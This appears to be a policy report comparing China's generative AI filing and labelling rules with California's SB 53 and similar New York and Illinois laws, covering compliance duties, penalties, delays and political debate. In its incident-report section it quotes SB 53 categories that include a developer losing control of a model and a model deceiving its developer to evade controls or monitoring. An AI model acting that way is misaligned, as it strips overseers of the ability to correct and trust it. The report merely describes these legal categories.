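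For an open-weight frontier model, SB 53 probably still requires more work from a large developer, which has to assess catastrophic risks under its framework and publish a summary. The Chinese registration looks quicker, but the ministry may soon be able to refuse the developer a licence, a power California does not have over releases.

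## What duties and penalties apply once a service is running?

After launch, a Chinese provider has more routine work than an American frontier developer. It must label what its service generates, verify its users, handle complaints and remove illegal content, and the authorities can suspend the service if it doesn't comply. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts mainly require developers to report serious incidents, and developers that don't can be fined. None of the three covers labelling, which California regulates in a separate law, the AI Transparency Act. That law is the fair comparison for China's labelling rules.

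### Visible and hidden labels

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA's English version, 2025) provide for explicit and implicit labels on text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. An explicit label is something users can see or hear, such as a line of text in the corner of a picture. An implicit label is metadata stored in the file that identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number.

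Services must put the hidden label on everything they generate, but the visible one only on content that might confuse or mislead the public, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab. The visible label requirement is still broad, because the national standard's examples of potentially misleading services include chatbots, voice imitation, face swapping, music creation and text-to-video tools.

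That standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day as the measures. Unlike the recommended standard used for the filing tests, it is mandatory, and it is detailed enough for an engineer to work from directly. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the height of the lettering on an image must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side. An audio clip needs either a spoken notice or a short, long, short, short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

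### One video from creation to upload

If someone in China asks a video app for a clip of a flooded street, the app's provider must put a notice such as "AI-generated" at the edge or in a corner of the opening frame and keep it on screen for at least two seconds. In a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel frame, the lettering must be at least 54 pixels high.

When the user downloads the clip, the file must still contain the visible notice. The provider must also add a metadata field named "AIGC" that contains the value 1, meaning the clip is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a number identifying the clip. The measures encourage providers to add a digital watermark to the picture itself but do not require one.

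If a user asks for a copy without the notice, the provider can supply one as long as its service agreement makes the user's labelling duties clear, but it must keep a log for at least six months. The hidden label stays in the file.

The user must declare that the clip is AI-generated when uploading it. The social network also checks the metadata, and what it must do next depends on what it finds.

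| What the platform finds | Notice it must add | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label showing that the clip is AI-generated | The clip is AI-generated | 1 |
| No hidden label, but a declaration from the user | The clip may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The clip is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

In all three cases, the platform also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. If the user has removed the labels and not declared that the clip is AI-generated, and the platform detects no other trace of AI generation, viewers will see the clip without a warning.

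Before listing the video app, an app store must ask whether the app offers generative AI and, if so, check the developer's labelling documents. The developer must also submit labelling material with its pre-launch filing. The measures forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering or hiding a label, or from supplying tools for doing so.

### How well the labels work

Labels are easy to remove. OCPL found that taking a screenshot, changing the file format or re-exporting from editing software can strip the metadata, and that sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible marks. Platforms then have to rely on detection software and human reviewers. Commercial detectors that scored 91% on wholly AI-made images scored only 55% on real images that AI had partly changed. Platforms also wrongly flag human work, and some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove the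 work is theirs.

It is less clear whether platforms must actively look for unlabelled material. OCPL describes active detection as a duty. But Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that a senior CAC technology official said the agency left detection optional to keep costs manageable. For the same reason, the hidden label records only the latest platform to distribute the file.

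The wording of the measures seems closer to the official's account. A platform must label suspected AI content that it detects, but the measures set no minimum detection rate. A platform with mediocre detection software could therefore argue that it complies, though an inspector might disagree.

Some providers may earn money from the rules. ByteDance's image and video generator Jimeng puts visible marks on free users' output and gives paying subscribers unmarked versions. The measures allow unmarked copies and do not prohibit charging for them.

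### The sanctions against Jianying and Jimeng

On 28 April 2026, the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI-generated content effectively. They were Jimeng, the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut) and Maoxiang, an app for interacting with AI characters. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problems, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law along with its rules on generative AI and labelling. The labelling measures leave penalties to other laws.

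Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) notes that the CAC gave no details of the penalties, and neither news report mentions a suspension or a fine on the company. The sanctions on individual employees may have been the harshest. A manager who could be personally punished for a missing label has good reason to be stricter than the company's financial interests would justify.

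Regulators can inspect only a tiny share of what people make with generative AI. China has 602 million users of the technology and produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The CAC therefore relies heavily on temporary campaigns. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the CAC started a four-month campaign against AI disinformation and other abuses two days after the ByteDance announcement. The campaign also examined whether large models had complied with registration requirements.

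In early June, during that campaign, OCPL still found many unlabeled videos on WeChat and the social network Rednote that were clearly AI-generated. It concludes that regulators tolerate some non-compliance and use campaigns to keep it within limits. This makes the daily burden lighter than the written rules suggest, but a company cannot know in advance how much regulators will tolerate.

### California's AI Transparency Act

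California enacted the AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). Another amendment, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately.

Descriptions of the act written before October are therefore out of date. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), for example, correctly says that the August version covered services with more than one million monthly visitors or users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, with exemptions for certain video games and, until 2029, for assistive technology.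 A three-person company with a public image generator now has to comply, although SB 53 would usually exempt the company.

A provider has three main duties:

- It must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, as far as this is technically feasible. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, and it indicates whether the system created or altered the content.
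- It must offer a free tool that lets people check whether its system created or altered a file.
- If it knows that a licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it must end the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it.

The act originally required providers to give users the option of a visible label, but SB 1000 dropped that duty. The governor signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks on the same day as SB 1000, according to *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

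| | China's labelling measures | California's AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Covered | Not covered |
| Visible label | Required if the content could mislead the public | Not required since 30 September 2026 |
| Hidden label | Required | Required for images, video and audio, where technically feasible |
| Free tool for checking content | Not required | Required |
| Online platforms | Duties since September 2025 | Duties for large platforms from January 2027 |

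China's rules are heavier overall because they cover text, require visible labels and already apply to platforms, app stores and users. But California is stricter about the hidden label, which must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. A Chinese provider can comply by using ordinary metadata, which a screenshot removes. California's rules may therefore be harder to engineer for, even though they impose fewer duties.

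### Other daily duties in China

Besides labelling content, a Chinese provider must follow the deep synthesis provisions, which require it to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number, before letting them publish. It must also review what users enter and what the service generates, and keep the relevant logs. A company whose tool edits people's faces or voices must make sure those people have given separate consent.

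According to the law firm White & Case's (2024) AI regulation tracker, the Interim Measures also require providers to promptly remove illegal content, retrain or otherwise adjust the model, and report the case to the authorities. Providers must run a complaints system and tell people the outcome.

If a user gets a chatbot to produce a banned political claim, the provider has to delete the answer, adjust the model, and notify a regulator.

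The measures on AI companions and other human-like interactive services, in force since 15 July 2026, also set day-to-day duties. The CAC issued them with four other agencies, according to Morrison Foerster. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that providers must tell users they are talking to an AI and may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors.

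California is regulating similar products. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or the child's parent or guardian, can sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Companion app operators could find the risk of many private lawsuits more worrying than anything in SB 53.

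### Incident reports

California requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute's text in AGORA defines four kinds of incident:

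- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

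Only the last item covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. If spies copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would apparently not require a report. The statute encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will allow developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's analysis of New York's law and its *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both states keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

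If a developer discovers a reportable but not immediately dangerous incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, it must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 26 January. A company that operates in all three states will in practice work to the 72-hour deadline.

The report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Being ready to report takes more work, since someone has to recognise an incident quickly and know whom to tell. The developer files a report only when an incident occurs, whereas a Chinese provider could have illegal content to report on any day.

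China's guidance on generative AI incidents is less strict than its content rules. In December 2024, TC260 published draft guidelines that sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (Inside Privacy, 2025) describes these guidelines as non-binding. Separate reporting duties under general cybersecurity law apply to attacks on chatbots as they would to attacks on other online services.

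### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a serious danger from catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report, so it can be protected even if it turns out to be mistaken.

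SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as salespeople, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not list journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures.

A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. It must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

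Illinois has similar whistleblower protections, but the RAISE Act has none. These protections cost a developer little and could make the other duties much easier to enforce. An outsider can see whether a company published a transparency report, but usually only an employee would know that the company skipped a test it promised in its framework.

### Fines and suspension

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for each violation of SB 53, depending on its severity. The penalty applies to missing documents, false statements, failures to report an incident and breaches of the developer's own framework. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. Both states also have a $1,000 daily penalty for operating without a disclosure statement, which would come to $365,000 over a year.

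For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The total could be higher because the maximum applies to each violation, and SB 53 does not specify how to count a failure that lasts for months. A lawsuit might also force the company to disclose internal safety records, which could embarrass it more than the fine. But SB 53 itself does not give any official the power to take a model offline.

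Article 21 of China's Interim Measures refers most violations to other laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make them or the case is serious. The CAC can also have technical measures taken against foreign providers whose services reach China.

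The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), according to Mills. The personal information law applies only if a company mishandles personal data, but its fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue, and the authorities can order the company to stop doing business.

| | Maximum fine | Power to suspend the service |
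|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan for serious violations | Yes, under the wider Chinese rules |
| China, personal information law | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue | Yes |

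The maximum cybersecurity fine in China is therefore close to the maximum under SB 53, and the main difference is that China can also suspend a service. Suppose a Chinese company earns 1 million yuan a day from its only chatbot. A 30-day suspension would cost it 30 million yuan in revenue, three times the maximum cybersecurity fine, and some of its users would probably switch to a rival and stay there.

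Most companies would fear suspension more than a fine, because suspension stops the income they would use to pay legal fees. A fine has a known limit, and a company can set money aside for it while it fights the case in court. ByteDance's experience suggests that officials may begin with warnings and orders to correct the problem, so the threat of suspension probably affects companies' behaviour more often than officials carry it out.

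### SB 53's first year

Any SB 53 penalty should be public, because the attorney general can recover one only through a civil action. The main points of Mills' November 2026 overview name apps that China punished but give only the maximum penalty for SB 53. This omission is weak evidence that California had not yet brought a prominent case. It doesn't indicate how many incidents developers have reported, because those reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

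From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first incident report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

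## How long does compliance take, what does it cost, and has it slowed Chinese developers?

A Chinese developer that opens its own model to the public can expect official procedures to take roughly two to seven months. SB 53 imposes no official wait, and its main cost is probably staff time. The Chinese figures come largely from officials describing their own performance and from companies that sell filing services, and cost figures are scarce for both countries. It is even harder to tell whether the wait has slowed Chinese developers, because chip controls, scarce investment and state support also affect them.

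### How long the Chinese filings take

Officials in Beijing announced in February 2026 that the average filing time had fallen from four months to two. They credited one-to-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

The officials were reporting on their own work at a promotional event, which Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks Second Globally in 2025 Digital Economy Benchmark City Evaluation* (2026) describes as a press conference on making Beijing a global model for the digital economy. It is also unclear when they start counting. If they start when a complete file arrives, the average leaves out all the preparation. The average can also only cover filings that have ended, so it excludes a developer that has spent ten months retuning its model and still has no filing number.

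Most applicants also deal with an office outside Beijing, which may be faster or slower than Beijing's. Beijing had about 30% of the country's filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Guangdong had almost a fifth by September, with 195 filings, up from eight in 2023, according to 羊城晚报's *三年增长23倍！一图看懂广东备案大模型“加速度”* (2026).

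Companies that sell filing services give similar but vaguer estimates. AppInChina tells clients that a full filing can take several months, especially if the model needs repeated testing, and that there is no guaranteed national processing time. It blames many delays on mismatches between the paperwork and the product, such as a safety control that is described in the report but missing from the test version. A careful company can avoid those delays, but officials decide how many rounds of testing they want.

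Two other steps may add time. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that consulting officials before the formal submission takes one to three months. The easier algorithm filing typically takes up to 40 working days, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*, but a company can prepare it alongside the harder filing.

*AI企业出海（二）* (2026), a guide by 刘, 段 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun for AI companies seeking investment, draws on their own projects to describe the two levels of official review. It does not estimate how long either level takes.

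| Estimate | Who produced it | How much weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Two months on average in Beijing, previously four | City officials, on their own performance | Moderate for successful filings in Beijing, low for other places |
| "Several months" for a full filing | AppInChina, which sells filing services | Moderate as a rough guide, though it gives no data |
| One to three months of consultation beforehand | Tech Jacks Solutions, which sells filing advice | Low |
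| Up to 40 working days for the algorithm filing | AppInChina | Moderate, for the same reason |

The average wait cannot be calculated from the CAC's published totals, because the CAC does not publish the length of the queue. It accepted about 64 services a month between July and October 2026. If the queue is stable, the number of services in it equals the monthly acceptances multiplied by the average wait. The same acceptance rate could therefore mean a two-month wait with about 128 services in the queue, or a four-month wait with about 256.

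### What compliance costs in money

The best public estimate for California covers the state's costs of enforcing the law, not companies' costs of complying with it. Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by legislative staff, repeats an Assembly committee's enforcement figures. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, on eight staff and outside consultants. Taxpayers funded the analysis, but the department supplied the numbers and was asking for more money, so it had little reason to underestimate its costs.

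In the same document, the Secure AI Project and other supporters of the bill wrote that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored the bill, so this is advocacy, and the supporters gave no estimate of the hours or dollars companies would spend. Their letter also seems to describe an earlier draft, in which incident reports went to the attorney general.

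If a developer hired a compliance team as large as the department's and spent twice as much on it as the department does, it would spend $4 million a year. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 2% of the cost of a $200 million training run. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could be well above or below it, because complying with a law is a different job from enforcing it. A company that had never tested its models for dangerous capabilities would pay more, because it would have to build a testing team as well as write reports. Illinois's audit will add an outside fee from 2028, which nobody has yet had to pay.

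Chinese costs are even less clear. AppInChina's guide to the generative AI filing lists no fee and mentions only a free first assessment. The required tests probably aren't the main expense. If each check took five minutes, reviewing the minimum samples of 4,000 pieces of training text and 1,000 answers by hand would take about 417 hours, or about two weeks for five reviewers. Retraining a model after officials object, then testing it again, could cost far more.

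A missing filing can also make it harder to raise money. 刘, 段 and colleagues list the two filings among the first things investors' lawyers check, and warn that a serious compliance gap can obstruct a deal. Waiting for a filing number may therefore also delay a company's next funding round.

### One chatbot launched in two cities

Suppose a firm with $1 billion in yearly revenue trains a model for a text chatbot using 2 × 10^26 operations. Both figures are twice California's thresholds for a large frontier developer, so all of SB 53's duties apply. The model passes the firm's own tests and is ready for customers on 1 March 2027. The firm wants to launch the chatbot in San Francisco and Shanghai.

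The example excludes New York and Illinois and assumes the firm already has a Chinese company with the necessary internet licences. A foreign firm with neither would need longer. 刘, 段 and colleagues note that China generally caps foreign ownership at 50% in businesses that need the commercial licence for online information services.

The timeline uses Beijing's two averages instead of Shanghai figures. In the fast case, the firm consults officials while training the model, and the review takes two months. In the slow case, the firm starts consulting officials only when the model is ready. The consultation takes three months, and the review then takes another four.

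| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Does it depend on an official's decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco: publish the framework | Before 1 March | Before 1 March | No |
| San Francisco: publish the transparency report and open the chatbot | 1 March | 1 March | No |
| Shanghai: consult the local CAC office | December to February | March to May | No formal decision, but officials must be available |
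| Shanghai: complete the algorithm filing | By late April | By late April | Yes |
| Shanghai: provincial and national review of the generative AI filing | March and April | June to September | Yes, at both levels |
| Shanghai: open the chatbot | Early May | Early October | Only after the filing number arrives |

The Shanghai launch comes two to seven months after the San Francisco launch. The delay could exceed seven months, because a filing that fails at the national level has to start again, according to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology. But the seven-month estimate counts some months twice if the Beijing average already includes the consultation.

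The San Francisco launch could also be delayed. If the firm's framework promises six weeks of outside testing before any release, SB 53 requires the firm to keep that promise. The six weeks would fall before 1 March and delay both launches, because releasing the model early anywhere would violate the framework.

The wait in Shanghai could easily cost more than the paperwork. If the chatbot would have earned $10 million a month in China, a delay of two to seven months would mean $20 million to $70 million in missed revenue. The firm's rivals may also sign up some of its customers during the wait.

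For its next model, the firm would probably need to file only a notice of change in Shanghai, but it would need to publish another transparency report in California. The long Chinese wait therefore mainly affects a company's first public service, which China's leading developers have already launched.

### The same launch for a start-up

A company with 12 employees that trains a small model far below California's threshold can launch a text chatbot in San Francisco the same day without doing anything under SB 53.

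In Shanghai, a small startup needs the same full filing as a billion-dollar firm. If the startup spends 1 million yuan a month on salaries and computing, a wait of two to seven months costs it 2 million to 7 million yuan before it has any customers. If it has 10 million yuan in the bank, a seven-month wait would use up most of its money, while the same expense would barely affect the large firm.

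The start-up could avoid the full filing by dropping its own model and using one that a larger company has filed. The local CAC office would still have to accept its registration. AppInChina describes this process as more straightforward but gives no fixed time for it. The start-up would launch sooner but depend on a supplier that may also be a competitor. Switching would be a bad choice if investors backed the start-up because of its own model.

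This choice may help explain why local registrations have grown faster than full filings. The Chinese rules may be shifting small companies from building models to building applications, which could matter more over time than the months any one company loses. But the totals don't show how many companies originally wanted to build a model.

### Did the gate delay the first chatbots?

Hogue-Spears argues in Compliance Week that China's detailed rules sped up the launch of new services because companies prepare a complete file while building the product, which makes the review faster. The main example is Baidu's Ernie Bot, which opened to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect.

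Baidu waited longer than sixteen days to open Ernie Bot to the public. According to Singer and Sheehan, it had released an invitation-only version about a month before the April 2023 draft of the rules. The public opening came more than five months after that release. Baidu may have spent some of that time improving the product, so the rules may account for much less than the full delay.

Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 11 companies received permission on the same day. They are unlikely to have all finished their products at once, so officials probably chose the date, and some companies must have been ready earlier.

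Hogue-Spears also cites the rising number of filings, but that number can rise without any company waiting less. The argument also depends on regulators publishing their requirements and timetables, but AppInChina finds no single public checklist that covers every province. The advice to prepare evidence during development is still sensible, because doing so would shorten the wait in the two-city example by up to three months.

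Later figures suggest the system can now handle many more companies. The totals in the table come from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), MLex's year-end counts, the October total from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and a June 2026 figure that AppInChina repeats from the CAC.

| Period | New generative AI filings | Average per month |
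|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 137 | 23 |
| July to December 2025 | 309 | 52 |
| January to June 2026 | 240 | 40 |
| July to October 2026 | 257 | 64 |

The pace of filings nearly tripled between early 2025 and late 2026, but it did not rise steadily. The CAC accepted 120 filings in May and June 2026, half the total for the first six months of that year, according to 证券时报's *国家网信办：5月至6月新增120款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*. A developer that applied in January may therefore have had a very different experience from one that applied in May.

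Far more tools still go through the easier procedure, algorithm registration. According to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, the algorithm registry was gaining 250 to 300 generative AI tools a month in spring 2025. The CAC accepted about 31 generative AI filings a month in the same period, though not every tool needed a filing.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

The best Chinese models are only slightly behind the best closed ones, which suggests that China's rules have not seriously held back its best developers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) compares open-weight models with the best publicly available closed ones, using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind on 3 December 2026. *Open-weight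 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, a research group, October 2026) reports a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity.

Raschka measured the three-month gap using a model that anyone can download. Posting weights for download probably does not require a generative AI filing with the CAC, so the two-month average wait in Beijing may not account for most of the gap. The filing would affect the release date only if Moonshot held back the weights until its own Chinese chatbot was ready to use the model.

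Chinese developers can also reach users abroad without waiting for the CAC. By July 2026, Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to an industry ministry official cited in Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, and one user or automated system can download a model many times, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people use the models. It does show that developers have a large distribution channel outside the filing system.

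In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier, twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon did not need a Chinese filing number to release it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a filing system for public services keeps a country's developers away from the frontier. It does not prove that Chinese rules help, because America's strongest developers keep their best models closed and Chinese companies have put more effort into open ones.

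### Why the gap cannot measure the effect of regulation

Regulation is only one of many causes of the gap. Suppose chip shortages set Chinese developers back five months, cheaper training methods win back three, and the filing system delays them by one. They would trail by three months. They would also trail by three months if chip shortages set them back six, cheaper training methods won back three, and the filing system caused no delay. Raschka's figure is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't show how much the filing system slowed them.

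Limited access to chips is the most obvious other cause. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. Singer and Sheehan judge that the early effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the restrictions. By July 2025 they saw signs that the effect was growing, including reports that a lack of high-end chips might delay DeepSeek's next model.

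Chinese AI start-ups were also short of money. Their venture capital funding fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, and American rules have limited US investment in Chinese AI. But Zhang cites reports that at least 17 Chinese city governments had promised vouchers to help AI start-ups pay for computing power.

Regulation unrelated to the CAC's filing also affects talent, and estimates of how long a filing takes would not include those effects. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports, that provincial officials were screening the company's potential investors, and that headhunters had been told to leave its staff alone. Keeping researchers from leaving may help DeepSeek in the short run, but the travel limits could cut them off from colleagues abroad.

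Singer and Sheehan argue that the gap also influences the rules, because Beijing loosens control when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, officials softened the draft Interim Measures, which would have required all training data and output to be true and accurate. If Singer and Sheehan are right, stricter rules will tend to coincide with a narrower gap even if the rules have no effect on progress. Someone looking only at that correlation could wrongly conclude that strict regulation improves AI.

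If each province published the dates of applications and decisions, researchers could compare companies in Beijing before and after the average wait fell from four months to two, using similar companies in slower provinces as a control group. They could also compare when a developer released a model abroad with when its first Chinese service opened. Without such comparisons, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the filing system delays some public services in China by months and has not stopped the country's best developers from staying close to the frontier.

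### Zhang's case for a Chinese advantage

Zhang, a legal scholar, argued in early 2024 that China's rules look strict but that lenient enforcement may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The Chinese government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so regulating them harshly would hurt its own interests. A weak economy and American chip controls gave it further reasons to hold back.

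In Zhang's view, the Interim Measures matter less for the duties they impose than for signalling to local officials, judges and investors that Beijing wants the industry to grow. Zhang cites a November 2023 ruling in which a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image, which made such tools more attractive to commercial users. Zhang also relies on the lawyers' reports of a lighter, local procedure, which come from interviews in December 2023. According to the paper, no Chinese AI company had yet been held liable under the new rules.

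Zhang's comparison with the United States is based mainly on lawsuits. Zhang describes American regulation as relatively lenient but notes that AI companies faced private claims over copyright, privacy, defamation and discrimination. Some companies were already paying publishers for content. The paper predates all three state frontier laws, so it is not evidence that SB 53 puts American companies at a disadvantage. If Zhang is right about the source of the Chinese advantage, repealing SB 53 would leave most of that advantage in place.

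Several developments since 2024 support the claim that enforcement has become easier on companies. In August 2024, the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) promised to reduce their compliance costs, and Beijing's average filing time has reportedly halved since then. On 9 November 2026, the CAC replaced two older filing systems with a single online system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings, saying it wanted to make filing more standardised and convenient. The new system should save companies some duplicate paperwork, but the CAC did not mention shorter tests or a deadline for decisions in its announcement.

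The CAC may have made these changes to AI filings partly because it had too many to process, and not only out of leniency. Bit Wise notes that the agency relaxed its security assessments for data exports in spring 2024, partly because it could not keep up with the applications. Either a heavy workload or a wish to promote growth could lead an agency to simplify its procedure, but an overloaded agency might become stricter again once it had more staff or better testing software.

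Other evidence weakens Zhang's argument. The paper itself calls the security assessment a licensing requirement and cites lawyers who found it more demanding and time-consuming than earlier assessments of online services. The claim that nobody had been held to account is also out of date. Regulators punished staff at ByteDance in April 2026 for labelling failures, and Chambers reports that the founder of a service called Alien Chat is being prosecuted over pornographic content that its AI generated. According to AppInChina, the CAC also targeted missing filings and registrations in its 2026 enforcement campaign.

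Zhang is more convincing in arguing that China's filing process has become easier than in estimating the size of any advantage. Filing is faster, and many more companies complete it. But even with Beijing's shorter average wait, a company launching its own public chatbot in China must still wait for a decision that SB 53 does not require. Any advantage for Chinese developers would have to come from something else, such as fewer lawsuits or more state support.

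Zhang also expected the advantage to shrink as Chinese companies expanded abroad and had to follow foreign rules. SB 53 is now one of those rules. A large Chinese developer that offered a frontier model in California would have to comply with it as well as with China's filing requirements.

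## How have opponents of state AI laws used or ignored China's rules?

Since early 2025, leading opponents of state AI laws have often cited the race with China but rarely mentioned China's AI rules. The main exception is Donald Trump, who said in December 2025 that Chinese companies have a single place to go for government approvals. His statement is roughly correct, and it implies that Chinese companies need approvals.

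### OpenAI's proposals of March 2025

In early 2025 the White House asked for ideas for an "AI Action Plan". OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would shield participating companies from state rules on frontier model security. It cited California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024, as an example of such a rule. It also counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced since January.

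OpenAI listed four strategic advantages for China. It said Beijing can quickly mobilise energy, data, talent and money, and can use its foreign infrastructure programme to spread Chinese AI. It also said China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" created by American state laws, and from copyright rules that restrict American developers more than Chinese ones.

Regulatory arbitrage means profiting from a difference between two sets of rules, but OpenAI described only the American rules. It mentioned Chinese law only as a way for the government to demand user data. It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" but did not mention that the company had to register with the state. DeepSeek had first appeared in the algorithm registry nine months earlier.

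The omission of China's rules matters most for OpenAI's copyright argument, in which the company predicts that Chinese developers will have "unfettered access to data". The CAC's technical requirements already limited the illegal material in each source of training data and treated intellectual property infringement as a risk to assess. OpenAI was therefore wrong about the law, though it may have been right about the practice, since Chinese lawyers doubted that officials could enforce the rules on data.

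Other American developers wanted different things from the same plan. Google also asked the government to override a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, TechTarget reports. But according to *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025), Google accepted federal regulation of specific uses, and Anthropic asked for strong federal testing bodies.

### The 2025 moratorium

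In May 2025, a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the idea before a subcommittee on 21 May. He warned that European rules and excessive state rules were both squeezing American developers (Thierer, 2025, *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*).

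He cited as precedents Congress's 1998 ban on certain state and local taxes on internet access and its 2004 decision to hold back regulation of commercial human spaceflight while the industry was young. He said a moratorium on AI rules would leave states free to pass laws that treat all technologies alike, and that existing law on defective products, discrimination and unfair business practices would still protect the public. Some Democrats shared his concern, including Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who had endorsed a federal moratorium after signing a major state AI law.

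Thierer's testimony mentions China only as a rival. His example of bad regulation is Europe, which he says ruined its own digital sector. He also quotes the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, who said America would not be competitive if it regulated "like Europe or California regulates".

China's record is hard to square with Thierer's argument that heavy regulation made Europe fall behind. China requires official acceptance before a developer opens a chatbot to the public, which no American state does, yet Chinese companies are the rivals he wants America to stay ahead of. He could answer that Chinese rules interfere with speech more than with engineering, or that state money makes up for them, but he did not raise the question of why China has not fallen behind too.

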